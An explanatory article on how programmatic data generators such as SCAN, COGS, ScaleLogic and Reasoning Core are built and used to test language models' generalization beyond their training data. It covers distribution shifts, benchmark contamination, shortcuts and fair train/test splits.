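# Synthetic structured data generators for out-of-distribution evaluation of AI systems

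## Generated data and out-of-distribution tests: the background

A structured data generator is a program that builds sequences of symbols out of small parts by explicit rules. The sequences may be commands, proofs, strings of brackets or short programs, and the generator usually supplies the correct answer to each. Machine learning researchers use generators to study generalization, which is how well a system handles data that differs from its training data. Whoever writes a generator chooses every rule and probability, so they can train a model on one set of sequences, test it on another and state exactly how the two differ, which nobody can do with text from the internet.

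Most of the systems under study are language models. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, and it writes by choosing one token after another. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character. Pretraining adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token well across a large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training from these weights on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Many models also write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before the final answer.

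### A generator small enough to count

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 navigation commands built from a grammar. A somewhat smaller version of that grammar has three verbs, "walk", "look" and "jump". Each verb stands alone or is followed by "twice" or "thrice", which gives 9 phrases. A command is either one phrase or two phrases joined by "then", so there are 9 + 81 = 90 commands. The correct answer to a command is the list of actions it calls for. For example, the answer to "jump twice then look" is JUMP JUMP LOOK.

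The generator's basic parts, called atoms, are its verbs, modifiers and "then". A combination of atoms, such as "jump twice", is called a compound.

The rules determine which commands can occur, but a generator also needs probabilities. The simplest choice gives each of the 90 commands a probability of 1/90. Another natural choice is to pick a length of one or two phrases with equal probability, then pick each phrase uniformly at random. "Jump" then has probability 1/18 and "jump then jump" has probability 1/162. A distribution assigns a probability to each sequence, so the two generators define different distributions even though they can produce the same 90 commands.

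### In and out of the distribution

A model learns from examples drawn from the training distribution and is tested on examples drawn from the test distribution. A test is in-distribution when the two are the same and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ. For decades, the usual practice in language processing was to shuffle one collection of data and set part of it aside for testing, which made the test in-distribution. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviews 449 papers on generalization and describes how good scores on such tests repeatedly failed to predict success on other data.

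They can differ in more than one way. Write x for the input and y for the correct output. The probability of a pair then splits into two factors,

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x),

where p(x) gives the frequency of each input and p(y | x) gives the rule from inputs to answers. If "twice" meant two repetitions in training and three in the test, p(y | x) would have changed. A model that faithfully applied what it had learned would fail, and as Hupkes and colleagues point out, it is unclear what good generalization would even look like in such a case. Tests of generalization therefore mostly hold the rule fixed and change the inputs.

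Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, use a distribution's support, the set of sequences with probability above zero, to distinguish two kinds of change in the inputs. In a density shift, the training and test distributions have the same support, but the sequences occur with different frequencies. For example, a model faces a density shift if it is trained on the equal-chance version of the 90 commands and tested on the coin-toss version. One-phrase commands rise from 10 percent of the data to 50 percent, but every test command could have appeared in training.

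In a support shift, the training distribution could not have produced the test sequences. Suppose the experimenter holds out every command that contains "jump twice". These are the phrase alone and 17 two-phrase commands (9 with "jump twice" first and 9 with it second, minus the one counted in both groups). The 18 commands are used for testing, and a generator restricted to the 72 left for training can never produce any of them.

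A support shift requires more than leaving the test examples out of the training set. If the experimenter had picked 18 test commands at random, the model would not have seen those either, but any of them could as easily have been in the training set. For example, "jump twice then look" might be held out while "walk then jump twice" stayed in. A random split like this is still an in-distribution test, and it is much easier than a test with a support shift.

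The 18 held-out commands test compositional generalization, meaning success on new combinations of atoms that each occurred in training. Of the 72 training commands, 30 contain "jump" and 30 contain "twice". "Jump thrice" shows that jumping can be repeated, and "walk twice" shows how many repetitions "twice" calls for, so only the pairing of "jump" with "twice" is new. Lake and Baroni motivate the test with the example of a person who learns the invented verb "dax" and immediately understands "dax twice".

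The difficulty of such a test depends on what "unseen" means, a point *Towards Compositionally Generalizable Semantic Parsing in Large Language Models* (Mannekote, 2024) makes about the whole field. If the experimenter had removed "jump" from training altogether, no learner could have known which action the word stands for, so failure would not be evidence about composition. Removing only "jump twice then jump twice" would have made the test close to trivial, because the model would have seen "jump twice" in 17 other commands.

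Known probabilities also make it possible to measure the gap between training and test distributions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses total variation distance, which for a finite list of sequences is half the sum of the absolute differences between each sequence's probabilities in the two distributions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no sequence in common. The distance between the equal-chance and coin-toss versions is 0.4. The distance between the 72 training commands and the 18 test commands is 1, as it would be for any two sets without overlap, however similar their sequences are. Ranking support shifts therefore requires a measure that accounts for what the sequences contain.

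### Why ordinary benchmarks hide the distance

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, and a model's score on it is the usual evidence of what the model can do. Researchers can't tell how far a question lies from a model's training data without access to that data, which developers of the strongest models mostly keep private. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for cases where researchers suppose that test and training data differ but don't check, often because they can't.

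One remedy is the "live" benchmark, which contains only problems that appeared after the model's training cutoff. This excludes literal copies, but Voigt and colleagues object that it gives no way to measure how far a new problem is from the old ones, and a recent problem may be a reworded old exercise.

Even when a model's training data are public, their volume makes them hard to search. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data. They searched all of the data from the later training stages but only a 1 percent sample of the pretraining data, and that already came to about 260 gigabytes of text. (They note that some training runs for Meta's Llama 4 models used 30 trillion tokens.) They converted each passage into a vector representing its content,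 retrieved the passages nearest to each benchmark question, and had another language model judge which of these were semantic duplicates, meaning items that pose the same underlying task in different words, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other.

Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate in the data. So did 76 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. The search also found verbatim copies of about half the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, an error that the Olmo team has since corrected. Developers filter benchmark questions out of their training data, but the filters mostly look for shared strings of text. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the duplicates, the filters together removed 11 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and less than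 1 percent of the MBPP duplicates.

Leaks of this sort raise scores even on questions that never leaked. The search had found no duplicates of a third benchmark, MuSR's multi-step reasoning problems, in Olmo 3's data, so the experimenters could add their own. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of them replaced by reworded versions of half the MuSR questions. On the other half of the questions, the models trained with the reworded versions scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than the models trained without them. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the model trained only on ordinary examples got worse during training, but the two Qwen models showed about the same gain without such a decline.

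The evidence that the gain is confined to the one benchmark is weaker. Olmo 3's score on a related control benchmark stayed flat, but it started near chance, and one of the Qwen models improved slightly on the control. Still, a benchmark score can rise because the training set has moved closer to the test, even if the model generalizes no better beyond its training data.

One could argue that the distance between training and test data doesn't matter if developers bring every common task into the training data, because users then get a system that works and few of them will care whether it generalizes. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that this argument has force, but reply that developers should then say openly that training and test data are no longer separate. The reply seems fair for everyday uses, but it doesn't address what a model will do with a task that nobody thought to include.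 Benchmark scores can't show this when the distance between the test and the training data is unknown.

### What a generator adds

With a generator, the experimenter controls both the whole pool of data and the rule that divides it. Hupkes and colleagues think this is often the most precise way to measure a specific aspect of generalization. In the 90-command example, the rule depends only on whether a command contains "jump twice", and anyone can check that no training command contains it.

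The answers are also exact. The program that writes "jump twice then look" can also compute JUMP JUMP LOOK, so annotator mistakes are not a concern. When a problem has many valid solutions, the generator can include a verifier, which is code that checks the model's answer. *ReSyn* (2026) counts this among the main advantages of generating problems by program: one verifier works for every instance, and the same program often has a setting for difficulty.

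Finally, a generator can produce fresh instances on demand. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) present *REASONING GYM*, a library of more than 100 generators for algebra, logic, graph problems, games and other tasks, and argue that memorization is no longer a concern because no two instances are identical. Whether instances repeat depends on how many different ones a generator can produce. The 90-command generator repeats itself almost at once. Zhao and colleagues work with strings of two to six letters, and there are 676 possible two-letter strings and 308,915,776 possible six-letter strings. Voigt and colleagues list about 7 million distinct arithmetic programs. A fresh instance may also be very similar to the training data. For example, "look thrice then walk" may be new to a model that has seen 60 similar commands. If anyone can download a generator, its output may also already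 be in a released model's training data.

The drawback of this control is that the generated data is simple. Voigt and colleagues use programs with one input variable and at most six operators, and acknowledge that these are far simpler than the code in a real software project.

### Three uses

Researchers use generators in three ways, which differ in which distributions are known and therefore in what an experimenter can conclude.

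In a **train-from-scratch test**, the experimenter starts with random weights, trains the model only on generated sequences and tests it on others from the same generator, so the training and test distributions are both known. Zhao and colleagues chose this design to rule out leaked data, using models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights. In the running example, a model would train on the 72 commands and be tested on the 18. If it also did well on randomly held-out commands but failed on "jump twice", the missing phrase would be the most likely cause, since the verbs, the modifiers and the rule for answers are all the same. The finding would apply to that kind of model trained in that way, and extending it to a commercial system trained on much of the internet would take further argument.

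When a generator is used only to **test a finished model**, the experimenter knows the test distribution but usually not the training distribution. Testing a released language model on the 18 held-out commands would prove little, because "jump twice" is ordinary English and nobody held it out of the model's training data. The experimenter can still compare one generated test with another. Stojanovski and colleagues run the same tasks at an easy and a hard setting, so a drop in accuracy has a known cause in the test, even though the test's distance from the training data remains unknown.

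In one design, researchers pretrain a model on generated sequences and then move it to different data, typically natural language. They are interested in structural priors, which are tendencies, from earlier training or from the network's architecture, to expect one kind of structure rather than another. A model trained on the 90 commands, for example, might come to expect that a modifier follows its verb and applies to it. If it then learned a human language with that word order faster than a model that started with random weights, that would be evidence of such a prior.

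Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, train models on artificial formal languages before training them on English, a procedure known as pre-pretraining. Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, compare generated grammars with piano music, protein sequences and other material as first-stage training data. The first stage uses its own tokens, so a benefit in the second stage can't come from familiar vocabulary. The generated distribution is known exactly but the natural one is not, so the distance between them can't be calculated exactly. Experimenters instead measure how much the first stage helps or hinders learning in the second.

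## How a generator builds structured sequences

A generator's designer chooses its atoms and the rules for combining them. The program then samples a structure, computes the answer, renders the structure as tokens, discards duplicates and records how it built each sequence. These steps are trivial for the 90 commands, but in larger generators each step involves choices that affect what a test can show.

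### From atoms to a finished record

A vocabulary alone usually allows too many combinations. The logic problem generator in *SLR* (2025) pairs its vocabulary with a grammar that allows only facts that make sense. For example, the grammar lets a car have a color but rules out color for objects that can't sensibly have one.

Sampling starts from a seed, a number that determines every later random choice, so anyone with the code and the seed can reproduce an instance. Many generators also discard some samples. The generator in *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark for defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion, keeps a candidate only if a reasoning engine confirms that it contains the intended kind of reasoning. This filtering changes the distribution. If the generator keeps one candidate in four, each surviving instance is four times as likely as the sampling rules alone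 imply, and any calculation of the distance between training and test data must account for that. *ArgGYM* records the accepted seeds and the rejection statistics.

For the commands, the program finds the answer by carrying out the command. Other domains need outside software. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) presents a library of generators that passes logic problems to a theorem prover and planning problems to a planning engine. A program can also start from the answer. To make a system of equations with one solution, Reasoning Core picks random integers, say x = 2 and y = 5, and combines equations that hold for them until it has a system such as x + y = 7 and x + 2y = 12.

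Rendering turns the structure into the text given to the model. Reasoning Core can write the same table in several file formats, and the tool it uses for logic problems produces both an English sentence and the matching logical formula. An experimenter can find out how much a model depends on the wording by changing only the rendering.

Metadata that records each sequence's structure makes a controlled split practical. For "jump twice then look", it might list the two phrases, their verbs and any modifiers attached to them. The experimenter can then hold out every command that pairs "jump" with "twice" and later check whether errors correlate with command length or with a particular verb.

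A later paper also titled *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) describes a version of the library with 50 generators. Each generator turns a seed and a difficulty setting into a prompt, a reference answer, metadata and a scoring function. When a problem has several right answers, the training data use one standard form where possible (a set might always be listed alphabetically), but the scorer accepts any valid answer.

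### Probabilistic grammars

A context-free grammar is a set of rules that each replace one symbol with a string of symbols, regardless of the symbols around it. In a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), each rule also has a probability, and the probabilities of the rules for each symbol add up to 1. The coin-toss version of the 90 commands is a PCFG with three symbols to expand: C for a command, P for a phrase and V for a verb.

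- C → P (1/2), or P then P (1/2)
- P → V (1/3), V twice (1/3), or V thrice (1/3)
- V → walk (1/3), look (1/3), or jump (1/3)

The program starts from C and applies rules until only words remain. The rules it used make up a derivation, whose probability is the product of theirs. For "jump twice then look" this is

1/2 · (1/3 · 1/3) · (1/3 · 1/3) = 1/162.

The factor of 1/2 comes from choosing two phrases. The first two factors of 1/3 come from choosing "V twice" and "jump", and the last two come from choosing the bare verb and "look". Each of the 90 commands has exactly one derivation. In a grammar where a string has several derivations, the string's probability is the sum of the derivations' probabilities.

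Most grammars of interest are recursive, meaning a symbol can reappear in its own expansion. Suppose E becomes "E + E" with probability 0.6 and "x" with probability 0.4. If t is the probability that an expansion ever finishes, then t = 0.4 + 0.6t², and t is the smaller solution, 2/3. A third of the samples would grow forever, so the generator needs a limit on expansion.

Veitsman and colleagues set their depth limit at 16. They estimated a grammar of 2,664 rules from newspaper sentences that linguists had annotated with their syntax, then replaced the words with 512 arbitrary integers. The word classes "determiner noun verb noun" might come out as 17 301 88 450. Once a branch reaches depth 15, the program allows only rules that end in word classes, which they note slightly shifts the distribution. The sentences average about 349 tokens, far longer than ordinary English ones, even though the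 rule probabilities come from real text.

### Brackets that may cross

The bracket language k-Dyck has k types of bracket, and every closing bracket must match the most recent one still open, as in "( [ ] )". In k-Shuffle Dyck, each type must balance by itself, but pairs of different types may cross. A checker for k-Shuffle Dyck keeps a separate count of open brackets for each type. No count may fall below zero, and all must end at zero. The counts for "( [ ( ] ) )" are as follows.

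| Token read | ( | [ | ( | ] | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round brackets open | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Square brackets open | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The string therefore belongs to 2-Shuffle Dyck. It does not belong to 2-Dyck, because the square bracket closes while a later round bracket is still open. The string "( ] [ )" belongs to neither language, because the count of open square brackets drops to −1 at the second token.

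The crossing pairs are a simple model of crossing grammatical dependencies, such as those in Swiss German. Hu and colleagues generate strings by opening or closing a bracket with equal probability, using 64 bracket types, which gives 128 tokens. They give k-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck the same distribution of depths, so differences in depth can't explain why models trained on the two languages differ.

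### Functions, quantities and proofs

A chain of functions applies one operation to the result of another, and its depth is the number of functions in it. Suppose one function replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet and a second moves the first letter of a string to the end. Applied in that order, they turn ABCD into BCDE and then CDEB. DataAlchemy, the generator that Zhao and colleagues use, builds its tasks from such chains, and the arithmetic grammar of Voigt and colleagues produces nested chains such as sin(exp(x)).

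Each step of a chain has only one input, but a quantity in a dependency graph can depend on several others. The graph's nodes are the quantities, and its arrows show which others each one depends on. Written as a word problem, a small graph might read: "Ben has twice as many apples as Ana. Dan has 5 apples. Ana has 3 apples. Cleo has as many apples as Ana and Ben together. How many does Cleo have?" The program computes each quantity after the ones it depends on, so Ana has 3, Ben has 6 and Cleo has 9. The sentence about Dan is a distractor, a true statement that isn't needed for the answer.

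Proofs have the same shape, with premises leading to conclusions. A program could pick facts and rules at random and see what follows, but then it would have little control over how long the proof is. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, present ScaleLogic, a generator that works backwards. It starts with a conclusion, adds the premises from which that conclusion follows, then adds premises for those premises, and stops at the chosen depth. A proof of depth 2 might look like this:

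- Alice is a fep.
- If Alice is a fep, then Alice is a toma.
- If Alice is a toma, then Alice is a blick.

In ScaleLogic, the model must identify which of several candidate conclusions follows from the axioms (the given facts and rules). The generator first builds a complete proof for every candidate. It then breaks all but one of these proofs, either by removing a single axiom or, in logics that include "not", by negating a statement within an axiom.

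Breaking one axiom makes a conclusion unprovable only if there is no other way to derive it. If another rule also led to "toma", Alice might still be a blick after the program deleted the first fact. ScaleLogic avoids this by giving every new premise a predicate that appears in no other proof, so each conclusion has exactly one derivation. The program can therefore determine the answer without searching for it.

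### Cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each in one of K states. At every time step, a fixed rule determines each cell's new state from its current state and those of its two neighbors. Take two states, 0 and 1, and the rule that a cell becomes 1 when exactly one of its neighbors is 1. Starting with a single 1, the first three rows are

00010000
00101000
01000100

The language model reads the rows one after another. To predict the next token, it has to infer the rule from the rows it has seen.

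Choosing the rule is harder than running it. A rule needs an entry for each of the K³ possible neighborhoods, so there are K^(K³) rules. That makes 256 rules for two states and a number with 4,933 digits for sixteen. Many rules quickly settle into a fixed pattern or produce noise, which gives a model little structure to learn. Veitsman and colleagues therefore use a small neural network with random, frozen weights as the rule, and they tuned the distribution of those weights by hand to favor moderately unpredictable patterns. Their dataset has 100,000 runs from about 1,820 rules. Row width and the number of steps both vary between 10 and 100 so that the language model can't rely on one fixed period.

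### Recombining fragments of real data

The atoms can also come from real data. Hagmann, Staniek and Riezler (2025), in *Compositionality in Time Series*, start with the first 48 hours of patients' records from two intensive-care databases. They cut each record into three-hour blocks and assign similar blocks the same symbol, from a set of up to 160. Each record becomes a string of 16 symbols.

The method then looks for fragments that occur in the same context. Suppose three records contain the strings A B C, A D C and E B F. Both B and D occur between A and C, so the method treats them as interchangeable and replaces B with D in the third string to get E D F. To turn this string back into measurements, it takes the blocks for E and F from the third patient and the block for D from the second. Each block, including any average values that stand in for missing measurements, comes from a real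 patient's record, but no patient had this sequence of blocks.

Hagmann and colleagues compared the method with CutMix, which recombines segments at random. They trained a forecasting model on real records and tested it on real and synthetic ones. Compared with its error on real records, the model's error on CutMix records was 38 percent higher in one database and 45 percent higher in the other, while its error on the method's records was between 0.2 and 4 percent lower. Using shared context therefore produced more realistic records than recombining segments at random.

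They also conclude that the clinical data come from a compositional process, in which a patient moves through physiological states in a regular order. The evidence for this is weaker, because the theorem behind their comparison requires the two errors to be close for every model in a class, but they measured the errors only for the best model. Symbols built around randomly chosen blocks also did about as well as symbols learned by a neural network, so there is little reason to read the symbols as physiological states.

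The method also offers less control than other generators because nobody knows the distribution that produced the original records, even though the experimenter knows how the program swaps fragments.

### Setting the difficulty

Depth and branching together determine how large an instance is. A proof of depth 4 takes four rules and one fact if each step has one premise, but 15 rules and 16 facts if each step has two. Deeper instances are also longer, so a model may fail on them because of their length. To control for this, the experimenter can add irrelevant statements, called distractors, to shallow problems until the prompts are equally long.

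A generator can vary the choice of atoms while keeping the structure the same. A larger vocabulary makes each token rarer in a dataset of fixed size, and tokens can also differ in frequency. Veitsman and colleagues made two versions of their grammar data, one with equal frequencies within each word class and one with Zipfian frequencies, in which a token's weight is 1 divided by its rank. With four tokens, the Zipfian weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which gives probabilities of 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12. Both versions have the same distribution of sentence structures, so comparing them isolates the effect of token frequency.

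The composition rules can vary as well. ScaleLogic has five logics. The first has only if-then rules, and the next four add "and", "not", "or" and "for all" one at a time. Wang and colleagues can change the logic while holding the depth constant.

Each generator in Reasoning Core has a single difficulty setting, a decimal number that determines quantities such as proof depth, the number of variables and the length of a plan. Many of these quantities must be whole numbers, so the program uses stochastic rounding. For example, if the setting gives a proof depth of 2.3, the generator produces depth 3 with probability 0.3 and depth 2 with probability 0.7, which averages 2.3. This lets the difficulty of the data rise smoothly during training.

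Stochastic rounding also affects whether a test involves a density shift or a support shift. Suppose only depth changes, and it equals the setting after rounding. Training at 2.3 and testing at 2.8 is a density shift, because both settings produce depths 2 and 3. Training at 2 and testing at 3 is a support shift, because training never produces depth 3. The experimenter has to look at the depths to tell which shift a pair of settings produces.

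A single difficulty setting is convenient for training, but it makes failures harder to interpret. If it raises proof depth and the number of variables together, a drop in accuracy could come from either. *Frontier Learning* (2026) instead defines a level as one combination of a generator's attributes. This keeps the attributes separate but gives the levels no obvious order from easy to hard.

A higher difficulty level does not guarantee a harder problem, as *ArgGYM* warns about its own levels. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) notes that generated tasks can collapse into trivial patterns or become so complex that nobody can solve them. Developers therefore test their settings on existing models. Lacombe and colleagues ran GPT-5 on 200 problems per task at settings 0 and 5, and it failed more often at setting 5 on most tasks, but not all.

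### Different sequences with the same answer

A program can easily remove duplicate commands, but two different commands can still have the same output. "Walk thrice" and "walk twice then walk" both give WALK WALK WALK. The 90 commands have only 72 distinct outputs, because the 36 commands that use a single verb share 18 outputs.

Some of these overlaps are between training and test commands. The held-out "jump twice" has the same output as "jump then jump", which is in the training set. The outputs of "jump twice then jump", "jump then jump twice" and "jump twice then jump twice" also occur in training. For these 4 of the 18 held-out commands, the model has already been trained to produce the correct output, though in response to a different command. The other 14, such as "jump twice then walk", require action sequences that don't occur in training.

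How much this matters depends on the direction of the task. A model that reads commands still has to work out that "jump twice" calls for two jumps. If the model instead reads JUMP JUMP and has to write a command that produces it, the held-out item repeats a training question, and the model could answer correctly with "jump then jump".

Voigt and colleagues use a reverse task, in which the model sees 1,000 input-output pairs and writes a program that fits them. They group programs by observational equivalence, which puts two programs in the same class if they give the same output for every input tested. For example, x + sin(x) and sin(x) + x fall into one class. They keep both, since each is a different way to write the function, and remove only exact structural copies. For one of their datasets, they sample evenly across classes so that a function does not get more weight because it can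 be written in more ways. Grouping prevents leaks only if the experimenter also splits the data by class, since splitting individual programs at random may put one member of a class in training and another in the test.

Two different programs can end up in the same class if the inputs used to compare them are too limited. The programs x and √(x·x) agree on every positive number and differ on every negative one, so testing only positive inputs would merge them by mistake. Merging by final answer can also discard different intermediate steps, which an experimenter would want to keep when grading a model's chain of thought. For example, the two letter functions from earlier turn ABCD into CDEB in either order, but the intermediate string is BCDE in one order and BCDA in the other.

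### Shortcuts

A generator can also let a model reach the right answer by the wrong method. The simplest case is answer imbalance. Suppose the task is to decide whether random strings of six round brackets are balanced. Only 5 of the 64 possible strings are, so a model that always answers "no" scores about 92 percent. Reasoning Core counters this with a "balancing key", which limits how often any one answer can appear in a batch.

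Balancing the answers can introduce a new cue. If the program made unbalanced strings by deleting one bracket from balanced ones, every unbalanced string would have an odd length, and the model could answer by checking whether the length is even. A similar problem arises when ScaleLogic breaks a proof. If it always deleted the last rule, the false conclusion might not appear among the facts, and the model could answer by searching for the word. The program therefore picks the axiom to break at random from the whole proof. In a chain with one premise per step, it still picks the last rule with probability 1/(D + 1), where D is the depth, so the shortcut becomes less useful as proofs get deeper. Distracting rules also add ambiguity.

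Templates add their own cues to the answer. If a word-problem generator uses "together" only when the answer is a sum, a model can choose the operation from that word alone. If it always states quantities in the order of calculation, the model can follow that order without working out which quantities depend on others. Varying the wording and shuffling the sentences removes these cues, and using invented words such as "fep" prevents the model from guessing based on prior knowledge of real categories.

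Depth needs checking too, because ordinary sampling can make deep instances rare. If a command has a 1/2 chance of continuing after each phrase, only 1 in 512 samples will have ten or more phrases. If a model trained on this data fails at ten phrases, that may be because it saw very few such examples. Requiring a minimum depth creates what Lacombe and colleagues call "spikes", derivation trees that are deep but narrow, with little variety in their structure. Their sampler has a "bushiness" setting that forces trees to grow wider as well as deeper. Even a bushy instance can be easy. For example, in an arithmetic expression of the form "0 × (...)", a model can ignore everything inside the parentheses, however deeply nested it is.

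The answer itself may also be wrong. A generator gives exact answers only if the structure, the text, the stored answer and the scorer all agree, and Sileo and colleagues found that they often don't. Early versions of their own tasks confused ordinary mathematical notation with Python's conventions. They then audited two other libraries and confirmed serious defects in 13 of the 105 tasks in REASONING GYM, the library by Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, and in nine generators in the SynLogic library. One REASONING GYM scorer gave full credit for any answer that wasn't empty, and one SynLogic generator could display constraints that contradicted its stored solution. Sileo and colleagues were auditing alternatives to their own library and acknowledge that the audit wasn't blind, so the counts are a poor basis for ranking the libraries. The individual bug reports are easier to trust because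 the auditors reproduced each bug by hand.

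## Separating training from test data and measuring the distance

A generator records how it built each sequence, so an experimenter can split its output by any recorded feature, such as a pair of words, a grammatical role or the length of the answer. The choice of feature determines which ability the test isolates and whether the test is fair, since a wrong answer is evidence against a model only if the training data contained enough information to find the right one.

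### Whether the training data settle the answer

Examples alone never determine the answer to a new question. The 72 training commands from the running example fit the rule that "twice" always means two repetitions. But no training command contains "jump twice", so the commands fit equally well with a rule that "twice" means five repetitions after "jump" and two after any other verb. People prefer the simpler rule because nothing in the data supports the exception.

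Human languages have exceptions, however. Kim and Linzen (2020) give the example of "donate". "Emma donated the book to the museum" is good English, but "Emma donated the museum the book" is not, although "gave" works in both patterns. Someone who had only heard "donate" with "to" and extended it to the other pattern would be reasoning just like someone who works out "jump twice", but would get it wrong. Kim and Linzen leave such verbs out of *COGS*, their generated dataset of English sentences, and acknowledge that this is a simplification.

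If we leave out exceptions, we can call a split fair when a learner who assumes that every rule applies everywhere could work out the test answers from the training data. The running example meets this standard because the 72 commands show what "jump" and "twice" each do. It is less clear whether some well-known splits meet it.

### New combinations of familiar words

The full SCAN grammar adds a fourth verb, "run", and directions such as "left" and "around right". Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, on several splits of its commands. They tried 180 variants and report the best one for each test, which can inflate the scores. On a random split, the best variant got 99.8 percent of the test commands right. A network trained on 4 percent of the commands got about 93 percent right.

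Another split trains on "jump" only by itself and on "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination, then tests on every command that combines "jump" with anything else. The best variant scored 1.2 percent. When Lake and Baroni did the same with "turn left", the best variant scored 90.3 percent. The turning action appeared in many other training answers, since "walk left" calls for a left turn and then a step, but the jumping action appeared only in the answer to "jump".

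Researchers disagree about whether the "jump" split is fair. Lake and Baroni argue that the training data are sufficient because every modifier appears with several verbs. But nothing in the data shows that "jump" is the same kind of word as "walk", and they concede that a network might lack evidence for this. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes networks' failure on the split to a real regularity in the training set, where "jump" never occurs with a modifier.

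Lake and Baroni tested the idea by adding some combined "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy rose to 38.3 percent with 8 such commands, 77.8 percent with 16 and 88.4 percent with 32. Missing evidence therefore explains much of the original failure, but not all of it, because eight examples are enough to show that "jump" takes modifiers, and the network trained on eight still failed on most of the test.

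*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up by the same team, uses splits that avoid this objection. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the team criticized its own first results and switched to testing new combinations of words that the networks had already seen in other combinations, such as "jump around right". These splits are fair in the same sense as the running example, and the team still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally.

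*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Furrer, van Zee and colleagues, 2020) summarizes the 2018 paper's argument as follows: the actions in a SCAN answer depend very little on one another, so simpler networks tend to do better.

A split also controls only the data that the experimenter supplies. Furrer and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a language model Google had pretrained on a large body of text, and it scored almost perfectly on the "jump" split. They suggest that pretraining had already given similar words similar internal representations, so the model could treat "jump" like "walk". Mannekote describes a later prompting method that reached at least 99 percent on every SCAN split with 14 worked examples. The scores near 1 percent therefore apply to small networks trained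 from scratch, not to language models in general.

### New roles and new structures

In COGS, the model translates an English sentence into a logical formula. For "A cat smiled", the formula represents a smiling event whose agent, the one who acts, is a cat. Kim and Linzen trained networks on 24,155 examples and tested them on 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of gap in the training data.

Eighteen of the gaps are lexical, meaning that a familiar word appears in a new role within a familiar structure. For example, "hedgehog" occurs in one training sentence, as the subject, and the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". Other nouns occur in training as both subjects and objects, so a learner that treats nouns alike can find the answer. It can also work out the test sentence "The cobra froze". The cobra is always an agent in training, but the training sentence "The drink froze" shows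 that the subject of "froze" undergoes the event.

The other three gaps are structural, meaning that the sentence structure is new. In one of them, phrases such as "on the plate" modify only objects in training, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". The test attaches them to subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned". The training sentences fit both a rule that any noun can take such a phrase and a rule that only objects can. Kim and Linzen defend this gap by pointing out that children probably don't hear modifiers in every position either, yet still learn the general rule. This is a good reason to want a model to choose the general rule, but it comes from human learning and not from the training set.

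Kim and Linzen tested recurrent networks and Transformers, the design behind current language models. Accuracy was 96 to 99 percent on in-distribution sentences but averaged 16 to 35 percent on the gaps and was at or near zero on the structural ones. An overall score can hide the structural failure, since a model that solved every lexical gap and no structural one would score 86 percent. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes lexical generalization in COGS as learning to fill fixed templates.

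The scores also had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points across runs that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples. All the networks did almost perfectly on in-distribution sentences, so the training data did not determine how a network would handle sentences outside that distribution.

### Greater length, new symbols and new formats

Lake and Baroni's length split puts commands that require up to 22 actions in the training set and those that require 24 to 48 in the test set. Every word in the test commands also occurs in training, so a learner who knew the rules could answer correctly. The best network got 20.8 percent of the test commands right. When the experimenters prevented it from stopping before the correct length, its accuracy rose to 60.2 percent. Much of the failure therefore came from stopping too early rather than from combining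 the parts incorrectly.

Depth splits have a similar problem because deeper sentences are usually longer. COGS trains on sentences with up to two levels of nesting, such as "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", and tests on 3 to 12 levels. The network ended its answer too early in 90 percent of its errors on these deeper sentences.

To see how much length alone mattered, Kim and Linzen looked at in-distribution sentences with long answers. The recurrent networks got 68 percent of these right but at most about 2 percent of the sentences with more deeply nested modifiers, so length can't be the main cause of their failure. The Transformers got only 13 percent of the long in-distribution answers right, so length is a more plausible cause of their failure.

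The training sentences are consistent with a limit of two levels of nesting. Kim and Linzen justify the deeper tests by citing evidence that people understand three to five levels. People may struggle beyond five levels too, so the generator's rule determines the correct answer there, rather than what a person would do.

A COGS formula gives each person, thing or event a label, and deeper sentences are longer, so they also need labels that never occurred in training. No learner could predict arbitrary labels, so Kim and Linzen number them by the word's position in the sentence. The label for the word at position 40 is x with the subscript 40. A learner can work out a new label, but only if it notices that the number is a position. Labels seem to have caused few of the failures, since only 0.5 percent of the errors on deeper sentences had the right structure with the wrong numbers.

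Other details of the notation matter more. *ReCOGS* (2023) points out that COGS is meant to test whether a model can compute meanings but scores the model on producing formulas in one specific format. The paper identifies three incidental details of that format that strongly affect performance. The near-zero scores may therefore partly reflect difficulty with the notation.

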